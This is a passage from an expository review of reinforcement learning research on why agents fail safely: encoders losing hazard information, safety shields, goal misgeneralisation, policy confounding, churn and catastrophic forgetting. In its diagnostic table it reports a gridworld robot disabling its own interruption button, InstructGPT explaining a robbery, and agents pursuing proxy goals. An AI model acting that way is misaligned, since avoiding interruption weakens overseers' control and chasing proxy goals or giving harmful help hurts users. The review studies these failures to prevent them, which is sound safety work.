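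Average test scores can hide the same failure. *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces benchmarks in which some situations are far more common than others, and scores agents separately on the rarest 20%. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (2025) uses two of these benchmarks and describes rare states as a continuing challenge for conventional architectures. Low scores on rare situations may come from the encoder, or from later layers that failed to learn from features that were present.

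A weak incentive to keep information does not push an encoder to discard it, so a large encoder might preserve information about a rare hazard by accident. Researchers therefore have to test what information a trained encoder contains.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports such a test in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball to a goal in a maze containing a block whose position changes each episode. The planner uses a world model, a network that predicts how the latent state will change. The model's encoder receives the ball's position and speed, and camera images that show the block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, so that the same action caused a collision in one and was safe in the other.

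The encoder had discarded almost all information about the block. The two latent states in a pair were typically about 0.00001 times as far apart as those of unrelated hazardous scenes. Hazards made up 16.8% of the recorded transitions, so rarity cannot be the main explanation. The encoder was trained to predict the next latent state and the action taken, and neither task required it to keep information about the block. The result shows that an encoder can lose a visible hazard, but it does not show that reward training usually causes the loss, because this encoder was not trained on reward.

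### Putting hazards into the training signal

One possible remedy is to penalize hazards in the reward. In the calculation above, a collision penalty of 100 instead of 1 would raise the contribution to the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 1, far above the ordinary error. If the optimal Q-values differ enough, an encoder that preserves them cannot merge the two situations. But this works only if the designer anticipates the hazard and the training data include it. Even then, the network may learn to detect a harmless feature instead of the hazard if the two coincide on the agent's usual route.

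Another approach is to predict hazards separately from reward. Mootz and colleagues tested two ways of doing this against the original encoder. In one, they added a safety prediction to the world model's training. In the other, they left the world model unchanged and trained a second encoder only on safety labels. Each encoder fed a shield, a component that replaces a proposed action, in this case with braking, when a safety rule or model classifies it as unsafe. They set each shield to accept about 2% of all hazardous actions.

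| Encoder used by the shield | Scene pairs told apart | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model alone | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three shields met the 2% target or came very close, but the one that used only the world model accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. It could still detect most wall hazards from the ball's position and speed. The average miss rate can therefore look acceptable even when a shield misses far more hazards of one kind.

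With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no shield, and the share of episodes that ended in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. Adding safety labels to the world model helped little. This doesn't rule out joint training, because the researchers trained the joint model only once, with one weight on the safety loss, and the separate encoder also had a different network architecture. All the results come from one maze.

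No encoder can recover information about a hazard that the sensors don't capture. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a shield was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The shield succeeded in all 20 trials with a thermal camera but failed in 85% of trials with only an ordinary camera. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera's features detected overheating with 87% accuracy, but this fell to 63% when safe and unsafe cases counted equally, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

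Kim and colleagues then trained a model that took only ordinary images as input but had to reconstruct both ordinary and thermal images. Its shield lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at more variable temperatures than the shield with a thermal camera. The model seems to have learned from the extra training that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not how to tell how hot the pan was.

### The cost of sharing an action

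When a representation merges several situations, the agent must use the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, in all of them. This does no harm if one action is good enough in every situation. Otherwise the designer has to accept more danger or less useful behaviour.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated this trade-off with an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The robot was free to tip an empty bottle but had to avoid spilling a full one. The researchers set the shields to miss about 12% of spills. With only a camera, the robot tipped the full bottle in 14% of trials and the empty one in 18%. With a touch sensor added, it still tipped the full bottle in 14% of trials but tipped the empty one in 60%. The camera-only robot was about as safe, but it avoided most harmless actions because it could not tell whether the bottle was full.

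Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and measured the share of safe actions that were in the same cell as a hazard. To refuse every recorded hazard, a shield that makes one decision per cell must also refuse all of these safe actions. The share was 96–97% for the world model's encoder and 44–46% for the separate safety encoder. These figures compare the encoders but do not predict how often a real shield would refuse an action, because a trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell.

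### Separating lost information from a poor controller

If an agent acts badly, its representation may lack the necessary information, or its later layers may misuse the information it has. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, Li and Shen (2026) present a calculation that separates these causes. They study a controller that reads features from inside a language model and chooses whether the model should ask for clarification, decline a request or assist. This controller is not a deep reinforcement learning agent, but the calculation applies to any controller that chooses from a fixed list of options with known losses.

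Li and Shen compare the average losses of four controllers. The first sees the full situation and always makes the best choice. The second makes the best possible use of the representation. The third is the best controller within a limited family of rules, and the fourth is the controller that training produced. A representation is decision-sufficient if the best controller that uses it matches the one with full information. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5, an open language model, with 16 on/off features.

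| Controller | Average loss | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice with full information | 0.338 | – |
| Best use of the 16 features | 0.398 | 0.060 (information gap) |
| Best rule in a simple linear family | 0.444 | 0.047 (rule-restriction gap) |
| Trained rule | 0.466 | 0.022 (fitting gap) |

(Li and Shen rounded the losses and gaps separately, and they call the rule-restriction gap the "accessibility gap".)

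Each gap needs a different remedy. The rule-restriction gap fell from 0.047 to 0.007 when the rules could combine pairs of features. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of training situations from 16 to 144 cut the average fitting gap from 0.130 to zero. Neither change can reduce the information gap; that requires different features.

Two requests from the study show how an information gap arises. One asked for an acknowledgement, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other involved fabricated supporting documents. The controller received the same policy text and the same feature values for both, so it had to treat them alike. Human ratings of the language model's responses gave these losses:

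| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With full information, the controller would assist with the meeting and decline the fabrication, for an average loss of (0 + 0.100)/2 = 0.050. If it must take the same action for both, its best choice is to decline, with an average loss of 0.3125. The difference, 0.2625, is the information gap. Li and Shen picked this pair after looking at the data, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

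The result depends on how often each request occurs. If only 1% of the requests involved fabrication, the best shared choice would be to help with both. The average loss would be 0.008, compared with 0.001 with full information, so the information gap would shrink to 0.007. But the controller would help with every fabrication. A small average gap is therefore weak evidence of safety when the hazard is rare.

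Li and Shen also define a measure that ignores how often each situation occurs. It is the smallest worst-case regret that any shared choice can achieve, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best choice for a given situation. For these two requests it is 0.30, however rare fabrication becomes, and the controller achieves it by declining 57% of the time and assisting otherwise.

### Conflicts that pairwise checks miss

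The bisimulation metric compares two states at a time, as do tests with scene pairs. Li and Shen show that every pair in a group can share a good action even when the whole group cannot. Their example has three situations with these losses:

| Situation | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is perfect for A and B, assisting is perfect for A and C, and declining is perfect for B and C, so no action is perfect for all three. If the controller chooses at random, its expected losses in A, B and C are the probabilities of declining, assisting and asking, respectively. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/3 or more.

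Li and Shen prove that the smallest conflicting groups never contain more situations than there are options. With three options, checking every pair and every group of three is therefore enough to find any conflict. They constructed this example. They also found a similar conflict among natural-language requests, but it disappeared when they repeated the test. Nobody yet knows how often such conflicts occur in practice.

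### The SmolLM2 audit

Li and Shen's main test used SmolLM2, a small open language model. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activity using a few active features at a time. The controller's inputs were two of these features, each reduced to on or off, and the text of the policy that applied to the request. Two people rated the responses for safety, compliance with the policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality.

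On 96 situations from policy areas that the researchers had not used to choose the features, the information gap was 0.1166 with one autoencoder and 0.1082 with another, where losses run from 0 to 1. The gaps were 0.0345 and 0.0353 on an earlier set of 80 situations, but that set included areas used to choose the features. Removing the policy text raised the gaps on the 96 situations to 0.1484 and 0.1334, so the text supplied only some of the missing information.

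Safety made up only 30% of the rating, so these figures do not give the probability of an unsafe response. On the safety ratings alone, the gaps were 0.0521 and 0.0312. The calculation also treats the recorded ratings as exact, but choosing the lowest of several noisy ratings can distort the gap.

The audit tested a severe restriction, in which the controller received only two on/off features. Their four possible combinations would be enough to label three responses if the features were designed for that purpose, so the fault lies in which features the controller received, not simply in their number. Many gaps disappeared when the researchers supplied more features, but possibly only because each test situation then had its own combination, which the best controller could treat as a lookup table. This does not guarantee good choices in new situations.

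A similar audit of the warehouse robot would need the full state of each situation and the long-term loss from each available manoeuvre. A simulator could supply both, but only for hazards its designers had included.

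## Features that hold only where the agent usually goes

An encoder can safely merge two situations as long as the agent only ever meets one of them, but the merge can cause errors when something forces the agent into the other. Suppose the warehouse robot takes chilled bins to the cold dock by the north aisle and all other bins to the main dock by the south aisle. After a few months, it can pick the right dock from its position and ignore its load. If a spill then closes the north aisle and the robot carries a chilled bin south, it may deliver the bin to the main dock.

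The robot's own routes created the link between aisle and load. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In the standard examples of goal misgeneralisation, the misleading link comes from the training environments instead. If every training warehouse has its dock at the east end, the robot may learn to drive east rather than to the dock. It could try every route in those warehouses and never learn that a dock can be anywhere else.

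### Markov under one policy

Suau and colleagues define a weaker version of the Markov condition for a given policy π. A representation is π-Markov if it correctly predicts rewards and next latent states in the states that π visits, for the actions that π takes there. In the extreme case, π keeps the agent in one place. The agent always sees the same state and gets the same reward, so even a representation that contains no information is π-Markov.

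A π-Markov representation never needs more variables than a fully Markov one, and sometimes it can manage with fewer. The researchers prove that whenever it does, the policy has confounded it. In the warehouse, position predicts the reward if the robot arrived by its usual route, but not if somebody put the robot there with a random bin. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" means setting a variable by intervention,

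R(position, action) ≠ R(do(position), action)

The representation may also pick up variables that have nothing to do with the task. In a maze with a fixed start and no randomness, an agent that always takes the same path could choose its actions from the elapsed time alone, because the time determines its position.

### The Frozen T-Maze

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, -1 for the wrong goal, and -0.1 for each step. The agent sees its position at every step but the signal only once, so the network also receives a stack of past observations.

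An agent that moves at random needs both the signal and its position to predict the reward. A trained agent moves up from the start if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then follows that path to the matching goal. Only green episodes lead to the upper path, so from the second step onwards the colour can be inferred from position. The network can drop the signal with no loss of accuracy, or almost none if the agent rarely strays on to the other path.

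Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in this maze and tested them in a copy with ice in the middle, which made agents on the upper path slip to the lower one and vice versa. Averaged over ten runs, the return in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled on their preferred routes. After slipping, they could no longer choose the correct goal.

To check what the policy network was using, the researchers also swapped the colour in the stack of observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect at the top right of the maze. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the signal's influence on the first move kept growing. So the agents had learned to use the signal near the goals, then stopped using it there with further training.

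Every path the ice forces the agent to take was also possible in the original maze. Suau and colleagues therefore call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation, meaning that the agent fails on an unfamiliar route through a familiar environment. An agent driving on a wet floor for the first time would face the broader problem of out-of-distribution generalisation.

### Broader data as a remedy

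The remedies they tried all widen the range of trajectories in the training data. DQN learns from a replay buffer that mixes experience from many earlier policies. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, it did well both with and without ice, long after its policy had converged. With a buffer of only 10,000 steps, its performance on the ice declined because the buffer had filled with experience from recent, very similar policies. Keeping 10% random exploration to the end of training helped DQN even with the small buffer. For PPO, replacing the agent's action with a random one 20% of the time prevented the decline.

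Random actions also helped in Diversion, another small environment, where a roadblock forces the agent on to a row that it normally never visits. They did not help in Key2Door, where the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other, and cannot tell from its current observation whether it has the key. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) later calculated that, in a version of Key2Door, an agent that takes the best action 80% of the time lacks the key on only 0.3% of its visits to the square by the door. This suggests that random actions did not help because they rarely bring the agent to the door without the key, which is the case it needs to learn from.

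Exploration is also riskier outside a simulator, where a warehouse robot taking random turns could injure people. All of this evidence comes from grid worlds built to expose the problem. Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings, though they cite earlier work in which well-trained agents in a physics simulator did badly when started from states outside their usual trajectories.

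Another approach is to learn which variables actually cause the reward. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a toy environment in which one variable correlates with the reward without affecting it. Two standard agents did badly when the experimenters intervened on the environment. The worse of the two also trained on experience generated by a learned model, which had learned the same false link. An agent with a causal model correctly identified the variable as irrelevant. *Deep SPI* (2025) reports that learned world models can also become unreliable when a new policy departs from the trajectories they were trained on. This is a problem for anyone who uses such a model to approve policy updates.

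### What the advantage function changes

The choice of learning signal matters as well. Suau compared policies trained on Q-values with policies trained on advantages, where the advantage is Q for the full state minus the average value of all the states that share its latent state. He proved that

A = (1 − p)(Q − Q_other)

Here p is the probability of this state and action pair, given the latent state, and Q_other is the average Q-value of the alternatives. The more common a pair is, the smaller its advantage.

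In the example below, the representation contains only the agent's position, and the agent stands next to the door in Key2Door. Moving right earns a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Probability of taking the best action | Share of visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
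| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the first row, the average value of the position is 0.695, so the advantage of moving right is 1 − 0.695 = 0.305 with the key and 0 − 0.695 = −0.695 without it. Training on Q-values pushes the agent towards "right" with a strength of 1 on every visit with the key and not at all on visits without it, so the agent learns to move right whether or not it has the key. Training on advantages pushes the agent weakly towards "right" on the common visits with the key and strongly away from "right" on the rare visits without it.

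PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the test versions of all three environments, and those trained on Q-values did poorly. The earlier PPO agents had failed on the ice even though PPO normally uses advantages. Suau suspects they failed because of normalisation, a routine step in most PPO code that rescales the advantages in each batch. When nearly all the advantages are tiny, dividing by their small standard deviation makes them large again. Consistent with this explanation, agents trained with normalisation failed the Key2Door test.

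The formula assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from observed returns. If a network computes them from the same latent state, they suffer from the same aliasing. Reweighting also can't use a case that is missing from the batch. In the last row, visits without the key have almost vanished, so the large negative advantage applies to almost no samples. Reweighting still helps by making updates from the common case too small to erase what the network already knows. Suau does not claim that the effect carries over to more complex tasks.

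### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define it as an agent earning little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward.

The best-known example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

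The coin still had some influence on the agents, which missed it somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have. But training on 100,000 different layouts had not taught them to seek it, because the coin's placement did not vary. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further.

In a maze variant, agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner still went there after the cheese was moved. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still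 went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

When two features predict the reward equally well in training, the reward can't determine which one the agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that their maze agents followed shape more than colour. The results differed even though both groups used PPO and convolutional networks, so a developer can't safely assume that a preference found in one experiment will hold in another.

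### Training on the levels with the most regret

A developer who doesn't know about the proxy can't deliberately make 2% of the training levels expose it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find such levels automatically. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the agent's return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner. In minimax regret training, an adversary searches for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those.

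They prove two results, for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels can end in a policy that pursues the proxy if the levels that expose it are rare enough. Suppose training stops once the policy's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, and 0.5% of the training levels expose the proxy. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.005 on average, so it meets that threshold. If 90% of the levels in deployment expose the proxy, and following it lowers the return by more than 0.5 on each, the same policy loses more than 0.45 on average. They prove that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

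A policy within 0.01 of the minimax regret optimum loses at most 0.01 on any mix of levels in the specified set. This guarantee assumes that the adversary can reach the revealing levels, that the reward is correct on them, and that the policy can observe which level it is in (a weaker bound covers partial observation). The bound weakens in proportion to how far the adversary is from optimal.

The experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of revealing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Agents given ordinary training on random levels misgeneralised in two of the worlds until the share reached about 10%, and in the third until about 1%. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. The regret-based methods usually prevented misgeneralisation at much lower shares. The most flexible adversary, which edits levels as well as replaying them, worked at every share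 above zero when the researchers gave it the true best return for each level.

Without that information, the adversary has to estimate regret, usually by treating the highest return the agent has achieved on a level as the best possible. In Keys and Chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return on levels with few chests, so its estimated regret was low and the adversary passed over levels it should have chosen. The flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training in that environment. The regret-based methods also failed when revealing levels were extremely rare, or when they were absent and the adversary had no way to create them. When the researchers allowed edits that could create such levels, training succeeded even if the original mix had none.

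### Telling the failures apart

If the unwanted behaviour earned a high reward in the situation where it occurred, the designer specified the wrong reward. If it earned a low reward and no policy with the same observations could have done better, the agent lacked information. If a better policy was possible, the agent was either incompetent or effective at pursuing something other than the specified reward. Several cases are harder to classify.

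| Case | What makes it hard | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld robot presses the button that disables its interruption | It competently does what nobody wanted | Wrong reward, because pressing raises the return |
| InstructGPT, a language model trained on human ratings, explains how to rob a grocery store | Raters had instructions to put helpfulness first | Depends on how they would have rated a polite refusal |
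| Maze agent picks the yellow gem over the red line | Training never separated colour from shape | Goal misgeneralisation only if the designer meant lines |
| CoinRun agent gets stuck before the end | It misses the coin, as a misgeneralising agent does | Incompetence |
| Key2Door agent heads for the door without the key | It moves purposefully, but to no effect | Policy confounding that also looks like a wrong goal |
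| Robot arm with an ordinary camera lets wax overheat | Training and reward can both be sound | Missing information, because the image barely reveals temperature |

The Key2Door case is an example of both policy confounding and goal misgeneralisation, because the first term describes where a correlation comes from and the second describes a kind of behaviour. The remedy depends on where the correlation comes from. Exploration can break a correlation that the agent's own policy created, but only training on different levels can break one that holds throughout the training environments.

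The InstructGPT case comes from *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post by a group that asked the model's developers about it. The developers guessed that some raters would have scored such answers highly and others would not. If raters would have preferred a refusal, the model misgeneralised. Otherwise, the reward was wrong. The group expects this question to get harder to answer as systems become more complex. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur together, when a designer specifies a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

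### Does it help to call this a goal?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and Langosco and colleagues both use "goal" to mean a pattern in behaviour, and neither requires the network to represent that goal. Their definitions make no claim about what the agent wants, so a sceptic can accept them while objecting that "the agent wants to reach the end of the level" adds nothing to "the agent moves right".

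The word "goal" is useful if it predicts what the agent will do somewhere new. The goals "go to the wall" and "keep moving right" fit the CoinRun results equally well, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to distinguish them. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which rules out "go to the wall".

In a broader test, Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes. For all 276 pairs of 24 objects, they then recorded which object each agent reached first. They gave each object one score per agent, and these scores predicted the preferred object in held-out pairs 89.73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Training had not rewarded consistent preferences between objects.

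Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure how likely a path is to come from an agent with a goal. Their test compares how well the path fits an agent heading for some square with how well it fits a device that reacts by fixed rules to the cell in front of it. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. But the researchers had scripted these paths, and the calculation requires a list of possible goals and soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

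In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with a learned model of the environment and a learned model of reward. A better environment model should make the agent more competent. But if the reward model is biased, this can make things worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome.

None of this shows that the network stores a goal. In CoinRun, the value function gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy carried on through the wall, so two parts of the same agent favoured different outcomes. Ngo and colleagues reserve the term "internally-represented goals" for policies that choose behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes, and they leave open how far existing policies without an explicit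 model do this. The sceptic is right about the inner workings, but the description is still useful.

### Repair or entrenchment

More learning does not automatically correct a bad feature, and in the Frozen T-Maze it caused the problem. Between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, training on the usual paths removed the signal from the later decisions. A robot that keeps learning on its normal route would have the same problem.

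To repair the feature, the agent needs experience in which the feature and the true cause differ, with a reward that depends on the difference. If the ice stayed in the maze, PPO training would collect such episodes, and the agent would lose reward for each wrong goal. The experiment with random actions makes recovery plausible, although it tested prevention rather than repair. Repair would be harder for a deployed CoinRun agent. Running past the coin would teach it that reaching the end of the level no longer earns reward, but it would have to touch the coin to learn that the coin does. Any repair could also be temporary. Once the warehouse staff clear the spill, the robot returns to its old routes, and it can lose the feature again unless its replay buffer keeps the detours.

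Old preferences can get in the way of new ones. When Brown and Young trained agents on a second object, the features of the first kept much of their appeal. If the two objects shared a feature, its value grew, and the agents valued the new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. This suggests that levels with the coin still mostly on the right would be poor material for retraining, because the old feature would go on earning reward. (They trained each agent only once, in one type of maze.)

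Rebalancing the data can help when somebody knows which examples to change. *CUPID* (2025) describes a real robot that learned from demonstrations to take a book off a shelf, pulling it out vertically or horizontally depending on whether another book lay on top. The horizontal pulls in the demonstrations had a white background, and the robot often pulled horizontally when it saw one, even when this made the upper book fall. It succeeded only 44% of the time. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, it succeeded 84% of the time. Targeted training may fix only the cases it covers. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built language models that generalise badly. In these models, reinforcement learning on one group of tasks could drive accuracy to zero on identical questions with a different label, and later rounds fixed only the groups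 they covered.

An agent that keeps learning can also correct its behavior too late. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes an agent that harvested trees and never stopped learning. It learned to chop as fast as possible and wiped the trees out, although slower chopping would have earned more in the long run. The agent recovered after the trees eventually grew back, but it never could have if their extinction had been permanent.

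## How updates spread through shared features: churn, forgetting and collapse

The agents in the Frozen T-Maze lost a useful feature because they kept training on their usual paths. An update can also change what an agent does in situations outside the training batch, because a neural network uses the same weights for every input. The effects range from a few changed actions after one update to an agent that behaves the same way in every situation.

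### How one update reaches other states

Suppose the warehouse robot's encoder outputs two numbers, and the value estimate for "forward" is a weighted sum of them. An empty aisle has the latent state (1, 0.5), and an aisle with a worker crouching at the far end has (0.8, 0.6). In the empty aisle, the target for "forward" is 0.4 higher than the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × 0.4 × (1, 0.5) = (0.04, 0.02) to the two weights.

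The estimate for "forward" in the empty aisle rises by 0.04 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.05. The estimate for "forward" in the aisle with the worker also rises, by 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.044. If the estimates in that aisle were 0.50 for "forward" and 0.53 for "stop", "forward" now has 0.544 and the robot drives on, even though it gathered no new experience with workers.

For any two states x and y with latent states z(x) and z(y), an update on x changes the estimate for the same action in y by

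η × (error at x) × z(x) · z(y)

The last term is the dot product of the two latent states, here 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1. In a table of Q-values, every state has its own entry, so the product is zero for different states and updating one state doesn't change the values of the others.

This formula covers only the last layer, but training a deep network also changes the encoder. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) gives the general version, which replaces each latent state with a gradient, a list of how strongly each weight in the network affects the output for that state. The dot product of two gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. The paper defines churn as the change in a network's outputs for inputs outside the batch. Removing churn completely would be undesirable, because generalisation also depends on updates changing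 the outputs for those inputs.

### Policy churn

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single update changes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value. It compared greedy actions before and after the update in states from the replay buffers of agents learning 15 Atari games. The greedy action changed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a common variant of DQN, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network.

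These rates surprised specialists. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number is about one. Over a typical DQN run of 10 million updates, the agent changes its preferred action about a million times per state.

Most of this change does not improve the policy. Late in training, when scores had stopped rising, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions. To find the cause, the researchers trained DoubleDQN normally on five games for 50 million frames and then changed one part of the set-up.

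| Change after 50 million frames | Suspected cause that it removes | Effect on churn |
|---|---|---|
| All data come from one fixed policy | Shifting data | Small |
| Targets come from observed returns | Shifting targets | Small |
| A linear approximator replaces deep learning | Training of a deep network | Large drop |

In a separate test, an algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the rest also reduced churn substantially. This makes sense, since a small error can reverse a small gap, as it did in the aisle with the worker. Giving the agents many redundant actions made little difference. Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn needs both a noisy learning process and a network in which each update can affect every state. A linear approximator keeps its features fixed and changes only the weights on them, so freezing a robot's encoder before the robot enters service might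 reduce churn, although they did not test this on a robot.

An agent can change so many actions and still score well because many policies earn the same return. In an Atari game, going up and then left often leads to the same place as going left and then up. But policies with equal returns may not be equally safe. If two routes to the dock take the same time and one passes a busy packing station, an update can switch the robot to that route without changing its score.

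### Churn as a form of exploration

Schaul and colleagues also found that churn helps agents explore. Their standard DoubleDQN agent took a random action 1% of the time. When they stopped the random actions after the first 2% of training, the agent still learned well in many games, because its constantly changing policy tried enough different actions. They then removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour by choosing actions with a copy of the network that was updated only every 120,000 frames. This sometimes lowered scores even with random actions. When they removed both the random actions and the churn, performance collapsed in most games.

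Switching off random actions therefore does not stop a learning robot from exploring. Churn probably favours actions the agent already rates nearly as high as its top-rated action, which could make it safer than random exploration when some actions are deadly. This offers no protection when the agent overrates a deadly action.

The agents needed much less churn than they produced, since refreshing the acting network at least once every 1,000 updates kept most of churn's benefit. An engineer could therefore train one network in the background while the robot acts with a fixed, tested copy, though each new copy would need its own test.

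Tang and Berseth designed CHAIN to reduce churn during learning. It draws a second batch of states alongside the training batch and penalises changes in the network's outputs on that second batch. CHAIN reduced churn in DoubleDQN and PPO and raised the return in most tasks. The gains were large for PPO with networks four times the normal width. After 10 million steps, the average return of a simulated ant-like robot was 4,917 with CHAIN and 3,014 without it, and that of a simulated humanoid was 4,831 with CHAIN and 2,998 without it, over six runs each.

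Agents may need some churn but normally have too much. This would explain why removing churn hurt them in one set of results while reducing it helped them in the other, and the result with 1,000 updates also suggests it. However, CHAIN can protect only the states it samples. Once an experience has left the replay buffer, neither the training loss nor the penalty includes it.

### How safe behaviour erases the memory of danger

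Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on new data. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, argue that it makes reinforcement learning agents repeat their worst mistakes. An agent has accidents, learns to avoid them and stops producing data about them. Newer, safer experience then replaces the accidents in the replay buffer. Without those examples, the updates no longer correct the agent when it drifts back towards the accidents, so they happen again and the cycle restarts.

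A heavier penalty does not break this cycle. A penalty of 100 can make rare images of people dominate the training loss, but only while the buffer still contains some. Keeping all past experience only slows the decline in their share. If that share falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, their contribution to the loss falls from 1 to 0.01, which is no more than small errors on ordinary images contribute.

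Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. A good policy moves right below some threshold and left above it. DQN learned such a policy quickly, but with further training it collapsed into moving right everywhere and fell off the hill. This is probably because the value estimates rise towards the right and, without recent falls in the data, the network extends that pattern to the edge.

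The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability that a state will soon lead to a catastrophe. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last few states before it in a danger buffer. It puts states from further back, and those from episodes without a catastrophe, in a safe buffer. The second network, called the fear model, always trains on equal numbers from both buffers, so danger makes up half its training data however rare accidents become. The agent's Q-learning target then becomes

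r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

F(s′) is the fear model's estimate of the danger of the next state, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The formula leaves out discounting. With λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, an estimated danger of 0.1 lowers the target by 4.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. These agents also far outperformed ordinary DQN in Cart-Pole. The researchers then tried three Atari games and counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced the number of lost lives. In Freeway, the agent with intrinsic fear learned to score, while ordinary DQN scored nothing in the time allowed. In Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the score, but the agent lost lives at about the same rate.

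The number of states that count as dangerous matters a great deal. In early Cart-Pole runs, some fear models classified only the last five moves before a failure as dangerous. By then the agent could no longer save the pole, and these agents kept failing. The researchers then counted the last 20 moves as dangerous. Showing DQN the catastrophes themselves more often did not help, perhaps because they also come too late for the agent to recover.

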